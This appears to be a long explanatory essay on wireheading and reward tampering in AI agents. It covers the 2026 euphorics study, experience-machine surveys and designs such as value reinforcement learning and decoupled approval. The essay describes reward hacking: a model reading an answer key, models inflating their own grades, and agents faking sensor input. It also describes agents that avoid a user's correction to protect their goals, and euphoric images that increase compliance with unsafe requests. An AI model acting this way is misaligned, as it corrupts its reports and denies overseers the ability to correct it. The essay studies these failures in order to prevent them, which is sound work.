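The closest machine counterpart to experiments that give rats unlimited cocaine is *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study of 56 language models by Richard Ren and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety. They set out to measure *functional wellbeing*, meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. They take no position on whether the models feel anything.

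Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how they did it. They gave a model the transcripts of two conversations, laid out as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices they fitted a utility function over experiences, in which each experience has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. In the standard form of this method, the probability that the model chooses experience A over experience B is

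$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here turns a difference in scores into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B and both spreads are 1, the model will choose A about 92 per cent of the time.

The researchers then searched for inputs that scored as high as possible, which they called *euphorics*. Some are passages of text, which they produced by reinforcement learning. One of these lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Others are images or "soft prompts" (strings of numbers that enter the model in place of words).

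To make an image, the researchers started with random noise, calculated which small change to each pixel would raise the model's preference score, and made those changes. They repeated this 500 times. Unlike ordinary training, the procedure changes the input and not the model. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walkthrough of the paper, gives figures for Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, which accepts images and text. The image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 rounds, and levelled off near 4.5. To a person, the result looks like coloured static. The models described such images as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a baby, or a Buddha in a garden.

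When a model ranked 30 images together with 644 written descriptions, it placed the euphoric images above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". The researchers had optimised the images only for the choice between pairs, but models' ratings of their own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their answers to open questions became more positive.

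The repeated-choice test is the most like an animal experiment. A model faced four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant natural images, one to unpleasant natural images, and one to *dysphoric* images, optimised for the lowest possible score. The model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric option 25 per cent of the time. Over 100 rounds, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose it 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent.

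The researchers call this a functional analogue of addiction. *Deconstruct* (2026), a machine-written commentary, quotes their definition, which requires that the model strongly prefer euphorics to every alternative and that exposure increase "the desire for further exposure". The test supports the first part fairly well, but it doesn't establish the second. A model that has learned which option leads to the best images will return to it whether or not the images have increased its desire for them, just as a rat will return to the one lever of four that delivers food. To show that the desire grows, the experimenters would have to find that a model gives up more for the same image after many exposures than after a few.

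What the models gave up in the study depended heavily on how the researchers asked. In what the Center for AI Safety calls "contrived settings", models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life, but they were choosing between descriptions and no life was at stake. When the researchers instead offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests, models complied more often than when offered neutral images. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that such incentives generally raised compliance by no more than 10 percentage points, and usually by less than 5. This smaller effect is better evidence of what a model would trade, because the model had to do something it would normally refuse.

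Euphoric images caused no meaningful drop in performance on five standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, conversation, following instructions and programming. This counts against the idea that the images simply confuse the models. The rats with unlimited cocaine did decline, but they had to choose between the drug and everything else. A model taking a mathematics test with a euphoric image in its input can't get more images by abandoning the test, so its score doesn't show whether it would if it could.

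An image that works on one model has little or no effect on another. Each euphoric seems to exploit features of a single model, so anyone who wanted to control a model this way would have to make an image specifically for it.

### What the preference scores measure

In the Fortune article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Ren himself suggests that a model that sounds grateful or distressed may just be good at sounding that way, because developers train models to give emotionally appropriate responses. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, asks in the same article whether the system is expressing its own feelings or playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

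Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, develops this criticism in an October 2026 paper. He asks whether anything in a language model, conscious or not, plays the role that *valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, plays in people. He argues that researchers have not yet tested for key aspects of that role, and that their methods do not adequately distinguish valence from several things close to it. For example, a model that picks one transcript as the happier experience might prefer that transcript or judge it to be the better conversation. It might also be working out how happy the assistant in the transcript would have been, or playing the part of that assistant.

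The way the researchers collected their data makes these alternatives plausible. They had the models judge transcripts after the fact and told them to answer in terms of happiness. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these choices and the models' self-ratings was 0.47, so either measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, though agreement increased in larger models. Simple readouts of the models' internal activity predicted their choices almost as well as the fitted scores did, with 82.9 per cent accuracy against 84.6 per cent. The preferences are therefore represented inside the model, but a value judgement or a well-played role would be too.

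Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measuring such states. They propose testing whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. A third test applies only to models that developers have fine-tuned to change the state. The measures agree moderately well for euphorics, and the evidence on prediction is the small change in compliance with unsafe requests. Jhaveri and colleagues also conclude from a survey of the evidence that ordinary inputs produce weaker and less consistent states than researchers create by altering a model's internal activity.

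Their own experiment complicates the idea that scarcity discourages cheating. They repeatedly rejected the answers of the model Gemma 3 27B, without otherwise altering it. The model expressed more frustration, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that repeated failure can encourage reward hacking. Abundance might then remove a motive for cheating as well as a restraint on it.

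In *Position*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) dismiss AI welfare altogether as "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Even if they are right, the repeated-choice result stands, because it is only a count of what the models chose.

### Why a preferred input is not yet wireheading

Researchers, not the models, made the euphorics in the study, using detailed access to the models' workings, and then showed the models the images. That looks more like reward hijacking than wireheading. But who made the stimulus can't be the whole difference, since a person who takes heroin is wireheading even though somebody else made the drug. In the repeated-choice test, the models sought out the image by their own choices, much as the rats pressed a lever.

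The more important difference is that the euphorics did not raise any reward. The researchers calculated the preference score from a model's choices but did not use it to train the model, and no reward signal in the experiment reinforced those choices. A cleaning robot that sat in front of a picture it liked, while its camera program still returned 0 for the dirty floor, would be neglecting its work but not wireheading.

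A model's use of euphorics would become wireheading if its preference score were the reward. Suppose a developer trained a model to keep its own functional wellbeing high, and the model could create images and feed them to itself. A euphoric would then give it full reward whatever else it did. A similar opportunity exists when another model, the *grader*, sets the reward. A model that showed its grader a euphoric might get high marks for bad work, if the image influenced the grader's marks as well as its preferences. Euphorics rarely work on a different model, so the model would usually have to tailor the image to the grader, unless the grader were a copy of itself, in which case the same image would work on both.

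## Giving the agent goals about the world instead of the reward signal

Several designs against wireheading try to give an agent goals about the work itself instead of the marks it receives. The agent predicts what each plan would do to the world, and scores the predicted world by the goals it has when it makes the choice. If its goal is good work, it has no use for an image that sways its grader, because the image would raise its marks without improving the work. Likewise, a cleaning robot built this way has no use for tape over its lens, because the room would be no cleaner.

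### Whether people already have such goals

People learn from reward too, so if they have goals about the world, learning from reward does not rule such goals out. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences in advance, and once in the tank she believes they are real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things as well as feel that we are doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. Finally, he thought we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

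Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an artificial agent that maximises reward would enter the tank, while one with a utility function over states of the world would stay out.

Most people refuse Nozick's offer, but their answers change with the question. Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told people they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Dan Weijers asked what a stranger should do if he had spent half his life, including most of his best times, in a machine. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure and leaves perception alone. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated Weijers's question but made the two lives equally happy. The table gives the results as reported by Rowland and the Internet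 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill | 53% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
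| Weijers | Machine for a stranger who was happier there | 55% |
| Rowland | Machine for a stranger who would be equally happy outside | 10% |

De Brigard attributes the pattern to status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for leaving things as they are, and concludes that refusing the machine is no evidence that people value reality. The bias probably explains part of the pattern, but it can't explain Rowland's result, because the stranger has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, and 73 of 81 people still chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the study because participants had no box to tick for "it makes no difference". But Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the two boxes. The studies fit best with the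 view that most people care about reality but will trade it for enough pleasure.

Some people said they would refuse Nozick's experience machine because they had responsibilities to others, or because they could not ignore a husband and son. Philosophers discard such answers, and Nozick had told readers to set these worries aside because he was asking what makes a life good for the person who lives it. But these answers are the most useful to someone designing an AI agent, who wants to know whether an agent can turn down reward for the sake of something outside itself. These people say they would, though they might choose differently if offered a real machine.

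The responses to the pill are less reassuring. A slight majority would take it, so many people who object to living in a false world apparently don't mind having false feelings about the real one. The pill is also closer to wireheading than the tank is, because an agent that alters only its reward can still see the world accurately.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Suppose someone offers a pacifist a pill that would make him want to kill people. After taking it he would be delighted with his murders, so if he chose by predicting his own satisfaction, he would have no reason to refuse. He refuses because he judges the pill by his current desire that nobody die, not by whether his future self would approve. If he expects the pill to lead to three deaths and counts each as −1, taking it scores −3 and refusing scores 0.

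*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect their goals in this way, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives an example closer to wireheading, in which someone offers a drug to a man who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament. The drug would leave him blissfully at peace with the world as it is, but he turns it down because the campaign would suffer. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives a similar reason for avoiding methamphetamine himself. He predicts that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

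The argument that an agent will avoid wireheading holds only if the agent's goal is about the world. An agent that wants to maximize reward under whatever rule is in force can rewrite the rule without changing its goal. An agent with a bad goal about the world has the same reason as the pacifist to protect that goal.

Byrnes also thinks people push the argument too far when they treat its conclusion as inevitable rather than as a very strong default. People often welcome changes in their desires over the decades and think the changes have made them wiser, which suggests that an agent can have desires about its own desires. For example, an agent that wanted its designers to be able to correct it might accept a change that conflicted with its other goals.

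### Utility defined on a learned world model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard computes an agent's utility from its world model in two steps. From its history $h$ of actions and observations, the agent first finds the single most probable program $q$ that could be generating what it sees:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q').$$

Here $P(h\mid q')$ is the chance that program $q'$ would produce that history, and $\rho(q')$ is a prior probability that favours short programs. The agent then works out what the hidden state of the world may have been, and averages its utility over the possibilities:

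$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is one possible history of hidden states. For the cleaning robot, $z$ includes the true condition of the floor, so its utility is simply the probability it gives to the floor being clean. Suppose that probability is 0.6 while the robot works. Tape would fill every image with spotless floor, but a robot whose model includes the tape knows that such images carry no information, and that nobody is brushing. The probability might fall to 0.1.

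Hibbard gives an example in which the agent can overwrite its own observations, a simple version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The world has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each true or false. They follow a fixed pattern, except that $s$ has a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong at every step. The agent can see $s$ and $v$ but never $r$, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches $r$. Once it has learned the pattern in training, it can guess perfectly, because $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$. If it overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate, and the 1 per cent errors build up. By Hibbard's numbers, about a hundred steps later it would be right only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, so it leaves its observations alone.

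This agent would lose accuracy and gain nothing by blinding itself, and the same should hold for many other agents with goals about hidden facts. Hibbard calls his result a demonstration by example, not a general proof. He also notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would place no value on further observation. It would still gain nothing from deluding itself, but it would also have no reason to keep observing.

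**Writing the goal in the agent's concepts.** The designer has to write $u_q$ before the agent has learned $q$, without knowing what the model's parts will be. According to Hibbard, designers can write the goal directly if they know the whole environment, as in chess, but cannot write such a goal at all if they know nothing about it. For our world, which falls between these cases, he proposes descriptions for the agent to match against whatever it learns. A goal such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" might come with Smith's address and photographs. If nothing in the model fits the description, or two things do, the agent fails or keeps searching.

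That plan is reasonable for an address but much harder to carry out for health, especially if the agent's model is a neural network that its designers can't read. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one network might record 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 and not state 2 as the pair (0.9, 0.1), while its retrained successor records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function written for the old code would then reward the opposite of what the designers wanted. Hibbard points out in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that the utility function has to depend on the agent's whole history because the model does. The function therefore has to change continually along with the model.

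An agent that acts on its beliefs about the world will make mistakes if those beliefs are false. Hibbard replies that such mistakes are a simpler problem than wireheading. If he took a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, for example, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply works for ordinary mistakes, which the agent has good reason to correct, but not for mistakes that benefit the agent. If a robot is rewarded for believing that a room is tidy, it benefits from that belief even when the room is a mess.

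If the robot scores a plan by what it will believe afterwards, it should edit its beliefs so that it thinks the floor is clean. If it instead uses its current prediction about the floor, it gains nothing from the edit, because it predicts that the floor would stay dirty. Everitt and colleagues reach much the same result for agents whose reward function takes their beliefs as input. Such an agent has no reason to alter its world model if it plans as though it would keep using the current one.

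They illustrate this on a grid where the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures stuck to a lens. A reward function that counts diamonds in the latest image gives the most reward to an agent that fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. A reward function based on the agent's beliefs can do better, because the fakes may come off, so a model trained to predict future images has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can look for beliefs that it misinterprets, which is reward hacking again.

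### Scoring the future with the present reward function

A designer who already has a reward function can keep it and change only how the agent plans with it. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function at time $t$, and let $S_t$ be the state of the world. At time $k$, a standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

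$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

the total reward that it will actually receive. A *current-reward-function agent* replaces $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_k$, the settings in force now:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The change is one subscript. It has the same effect as the pacifist's judging the pill by today's values.

The grid of rocks and diamonds shows the difference this makes. As before, the user corrects the mistaken weights if the agent passes, and two switches flip them. Here the weights start at −1 for a diamond and +1 for a rock, and the grid holds two rocks and one diamond. The table compares three plans by their reward per step once everything is in place.

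| Plan | By the weights in force at the end | By the starting weights | By the weights the designers intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the switches; gather both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Flip the diamond weight; gather everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user; gather only the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard agent evaluates outcomes using the weights in force at the end, so it uses the switch to flip the diamond weight and collects all three objects. An agent that evaluates outcomes using the starting weights has no reason to use the switch, because it would then collect the diamond, which counts as a loss under those weights.

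Such an agent still has to decide what to assume about its own future behaviour. Once the user corrects the weights, the agent will choose by the new ones, and it may push rocks back out of the goal area after pushing them in earlier. Everitt and colleagues call this *time-inconsistency* and describe two ways for an agent to treat it.

One variant predicts when it plans that passing the user will turn it into a collector of diamonds, which its starting weights score at −1. Consistent with Omohundro's argument, it goes around the user, avoids the switches and gathers rocks. It has not changed its program to get more reward, but Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user's correction as tampering.

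The other variant ignores the change and plans as if it would keep choosing by the starting weights, so it has no reason to go around the user. In the grid, the user stands right next to the agent's starting square. The agent walks past, the user corrects the weights, and from then on the agent gathers diamonds, as the designers wanted.

That good outcome depends partly on where the user stands. The variant that ignores the change neither avoids correction nor seeks it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks, so designers who use this variant have to bring the correction to the agent.

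An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals would not try to stop a vandal or a software fault from changing its weights. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice of design depends on whether, in a given application, it matters more that the agent protect its reward function from accidents or that people be able to change it. While designers are still unsure that they have the goal right, letting people change it seems much more important. Some existing learning methods may already differ in how they treat such changes. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming the agent will next choose the action that looks best, may ignore them, while SARSA, which learns from the choices the agent actually makes, may take them into account.

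Three assumptions support these results, and each can fail:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If rivals can read the agent's program, it might gain by rewriting its goals, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works. If it does, an agent that takes changes into account might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.
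- The reward function scores states of the world and not its own future settings.

An agent that ignores changes to its goals needs only the first and third. Neither variant helps if the reward function was wrong from the start and nobody corrects it, because both will pursue whatever the current function rewards.

### Treating reward as evidence

An agent can also treat its goal as something to learn. In what Everitt and colleagues call *direct learning*, the agent tries to satisfy the reward function the user has in mind, and uses the user's actions as evidence about it. On the grid, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds. It has a reason to seek correction that the other two variants lack, but it might seek correction too eagerly, for instance by interrogating the user by force.

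Everitt and Hutter apply the idea to reward itself in what they call *value reinforcement learning*. A judge with a true utility function $u^*$ gives the state of the world $s$ a score $u^*(s)$, which the agent doesn't see. The agent sees a reward $r$, which equals the judge's score unless the agent has altered its sensor, in which case $r$ may be anything. The agent uses $r$ to learn $u^*$ and tries to maximise $u^*$ rather than $r$.

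By itself this changes nothing. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind, left free to choose any action, values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser would. Their chess example shows why. The agent doesn't know whether it is supposed to win or lose, and it has two candidates for the true utility function:

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Agent loses |
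|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (losing is bad) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ (losing is good) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. Only $u_2$ gives a lost game a score of 1, so by faking evidence for the easier goal, the agent becomes certain that $u_2$ is right and that it has done perfectly.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent's choices with a consistency condition. The agent has two ways of predicting its reward in a state. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will show $r$, taking into account anything it has done to the sensor. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the true utility function gives the state a value of $r$, which it gets by adding up the probabilities of all the candidates that do. The agent may take an action $a$ only if the two predictions agree,

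$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s),$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that it thinks $a$ might lead to. If the agent loses with a fixed sensor, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, and $C$ gives it 1/3. The condition forbids the action.

With that restriction, the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

in which the observed reward no longer appears. Losing is worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$ and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent avoids losing. It can still learn, because a reward that it actually receives can change its mind. What it can't do is choose an action because of the conclusion that the action will lead it to. Everitt and Hutter compare this to opening a fridge: seeing milk inside should persuade you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you look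 is the fridge owner's version of wireheading.

They tested the design in a simulation with 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could report the true score, report its reverse, or be stuck at either −3 or 3, the lowest and highest rewards. A standard reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent accurately worked out the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions and chose only among the actions it was allowed. Under most settings, all the allowed actions left the sensor reporting the true score.

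With this condition, designers don't have to list the ways an agent could cheat. The agent compares two of its own predictions, which a designer may be able to query even in a model too opaque to read. But the simulation was very easy. The agent could move to any state, made one choice and received one reward. The designers also gave it two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate, so that it could match $C$ to $B$. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend the method to a series of choices, and whether it still works when the two predictions agree only roughly, as they would in any real agent.

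The condition also misses some faults. In the neutral position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. The agent has no motive to break its sensor that way, but it could still do so by accident.

### When the evidence from people is corrupt

Other methods let the agent learn goals from what people do instead of from a reward signal. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent watches a person act and infers what she wants. In one version of *apprenticeship learning*, it asks her what to do. Neither method gives the agent a reward number to seize, but it can still alter the sensors through which it learns. Everitt and Hutter expect the simplest versions to have the same weakness as the chess agent. A robot that found carpets hard to clean might show itself a recording of its owner waving it away from the carpet and conclude that she likes carpets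 dirty.

An agent can also be deceived without wanting to deceive itself. Suppose the cleaning robot learns where to work from its owner's gestures, and bad lighting in the cellar makes her shaken head look like a nod. Every time she tries to send it upstairs, the robot sees approval and becomes surer that she wants it in the cellar. If no other part of the house gives it any information about the cellar, it will never find its mistake. Everitt and Hutter's theorem does not cover this case, because they assume that sensors stay accurate unless the agent chooses to interfere with them.

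The standard reply is that a sufficiently careful learner would allow for bad evidence. In a direct-learning agent, that means giving it the right *likelihood function*, a rule for how probable each piece of evidence would be if the person wanted one thing or another. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn this rule for itself because it never observes what the person truly wants, so it has nothing to check the rule against. The designer has to supply it. The usual choice assumes that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, but this doesn't account for evidence that the agent has tampered with. If the rule instead makes the agent too distrustful of evidence, the agent may dismiss an honest correction as noise.

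On this point, Everitt and colleagues prefer an agent that pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless course, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent's actual behavior can't change that reward function, so it gains nothing by pressuring the user or hiding from her. It can also learn from experience what that function would be, as long as users respond to it the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. However, it may ignore a real correction that the harmless course would not have prompted, such as an improvement the user thinks of only after seeing the agent at work. As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent also ignore, when it plans, any change to the way it learns its reward function. If the agent stopped heeding the user, she could then change that process without the agent resisting.

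### Stopping before the agent learns the errors

All these designs specify how the agent should choose. An agent that has acquired its desires through ordinary reinforcement learning may not fit any of them, but its designers might still control how much it learns from reward. In Byrnes's picture of a brain-like AI, two processes run at the same time. One improves the agent's world model, and the other adjusts its desires to match the reward function more and more closely. Every reward function has errors, and the longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires will match those errors too. Byrnes suggests stopping or limiting the second process while letting the first continue.

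If designers freeze the cleaning robot's desires before it has ever taped its lens, it may later work out what the tape would do and still not want to use it, just as people can understand what heroin does and not want it. An agent might also keep itself from developing such a desire, as Byrnes does by avoiding cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them.

He thinks stopping all changes to the agent's desires after a fixed time would be too crude. It works only if the agent learns the intended goal before it learns the errors, which he doubts will happen. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the agent to keep track of what other people believe, so neither is obviously simpler. The second is also more closely tied to people's visible behavior, since they get annoyed when they catch a lie. An agent might well learn the second goal first, and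 stopping early would then preserve it.

Pausing learning more selectively might work better. Byrnes thinks human compassion works partly this way. On his account, a brain circuit learns to recognise other people when they are physically present and stops updating when they are not. People can therefore harm someone far away without being caught and still not learn that harming distant people is fine. An AI that is rewarded every time it breaks a rule undetected has no such pause, so it learns that doing so is good. Byrnes calls his hypothesis about the brain oversimplified, but it is specific enough for designers to try to imitate.

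Freezing an agent's desires makes it harder to predict in another way. If the desires end up matching the reward function, designers can at least read the function to work out what the agent would favour. Desires frozen before that point depend on what the agent happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used in its training.

Byrnes sees a more serious problem in how the agent's concepts may change, the same problem that made Hibbard's utility functions hard to write. Suppose designers find the agent's concept of human flourishing and fix it as a permanent desire. That concept is a loose bundle of associations, and it will shift as the agent learns. When a new case fits only some of the associations, a person would consult her own feelings about it, but the agent has no such feelings and might decide almost at random. One reader of the essay objects that current language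 models already reason sensibly about strange moral cases. Byrnes replies that these cases are not truly new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He offers no solution, and presents shaping an agent's desires too much or too little as a choice between two bad options.

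## Keeping the reward and its judge out of the agent's reach

Designers who can't be sure what an agent wants may still be able to control what it gains by interfering with its reward. In this second family of designs, the agent can still want reward, as long as it gains nothing extra by influencing its grader, the person or program that sets the reward. Similarly, a student who cares only about marks will still study if she can't influence the examiner.

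### When a model marks its own work

Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed the examiner altogether. They first worked out when an agent does better by controlling the measurement than by doing the task. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that one action always produces a reward of 1, that the agent can take it in any situation, and that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, which is less than 1. An agent that manipulates at every step collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest total possible. If it works for one step and then does whatever is best, it collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Working for that step therefore costs it at least

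$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}.$$

An agent that earns 0.6 by working gives up at least 0.4, however patient it is. The requirement that manipulation be possible in any situation is stronger than it looks. For example, a cleaning robot fails this requirement if its owner may switch it off for taping over its lens, because it can't manipulate anything once it is off.

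Africa and Ting studied language models that set their own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same self-grading instructions, so any difference between them comes from whether the grade set the reward.

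When its own grade set the reward, Llama soon gave its summaries almost full marks. Its reward reached about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest one, so more than half of the selfgrade inflation was overconfidence that no reward had encouraged. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward, and near zero or negative when it did not. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still had an accuracy of about 0.75, so a model can cheat on the measure and still do the task.

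Africa and Ting suggest that summarising fared worst because the task is ambiguous. A model that is likely to earn little from honest work has more to gain from a guaranteed reward. This fits their formula, in which a model earning 0.20 gains 0.80 by manipulating, while one earning 0.90 gains only 0.10. The scoring may also have contributed. The outside measure, ROUGE, compares the wording of a summary with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. A fair self-grade will look inflated beside that low score, which would help explain the large gap in the honest condition.

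The experiment is good evidence that training can teach even a small model to inflate a grade that determines its reward. The model doesn't have to understand the arrangement or want reward to learn this, so the result is weak evidence about whether a more capable model would look for a way to influence its reward that nobody had given it. A larger model might resist inflating its grades, or do it less visibly. Africa and Ting also warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades that have no effect on its reward, since people may use them to decide which model to deploy.

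### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Taking the grade away from the model solves the problem only if the model can't influence the outside grader either. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, expect that in important applications it usually can. For example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings could get her addicted to games. Her preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy, and she would rate it more highly. To study such cases, they built a simulated 3D world in which feedback is stored in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's reward, and the agent can push the blocks.

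Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to learn in such a world. It uses *approval*, a supervisor's score for an action that already allows for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent can simply prefer whatever has the highest approval now. *Decoupled* approval works as follows:

1. The agent picks an action to carry out.
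2. Independently, but with the same tendencies, it picks a *query*, an action to ask the supervisor about.
3. It carries out its action, which may interfere with the feedback.
4. The supervisor scores the query, and the agent receives the score with any interference included.
5. Training makes the query more or less likely according to that score.

Suppose the cleaning robot can sweep, which its owner scores 1, or press a button, which she scores 0. The button adds 10 to every score the robot receives.

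| What the robot does | Score when it asks about sweeping | Score when it asks about the button |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner gets feedback only on what it has just done. It gets a score of 1 for sweeping and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Suppose instead that the robot chooses its query separately from its action, and that it starts by picking each action half the time. Queries about sweeping then return an average score of 6, and queries about the button return 5. Pressing the button has raised both averages by 5, so sweeping still scores higher and the robot learns to sweep.

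The agent receives $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c$, where $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval of query $k$ in state $s$ and $c$ is the interference. Because the agent chose $k$ independently of the action that caused $c$, the average of $c$ is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for a common type of learning method, the average update is then the same as it would be without tampering.

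The method was tested in REALab, where an agent could collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Tampering was recorded whenever the feedback the agent read differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
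| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is presumably accidental, and the agent trained with decoupled approval tampered no more often. With a second learning method, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. But most of the improvement over ordinary learning came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent trained on approval looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it did use them when they lay in its path.

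The proof assumes that interference changes every score by the same amount, whatever the query. If an action overwrites every score with one fixed number, the agent learns nothing. An action that raises only its own score is worse. Suppose the button added 10 only to queries about the button. A robot that pressed it half the time would see an average of 5 for the button and 1 for sweeping, and would learn to press it more. A robot that pressed it less than one time in ten would still learn to sweep, because the button's average would be below 1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions if the agent rarely takes them, but have not proved it. They think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, and even REALab doesn't strictly satisfy it.

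People would also find this kind of approval hard to give. In the experiment, it came from a neural network that had learned the task with a secure reward, and training took roughly 100 million steps. No person could score that many queries, and a human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results.

### Graders that look for errors

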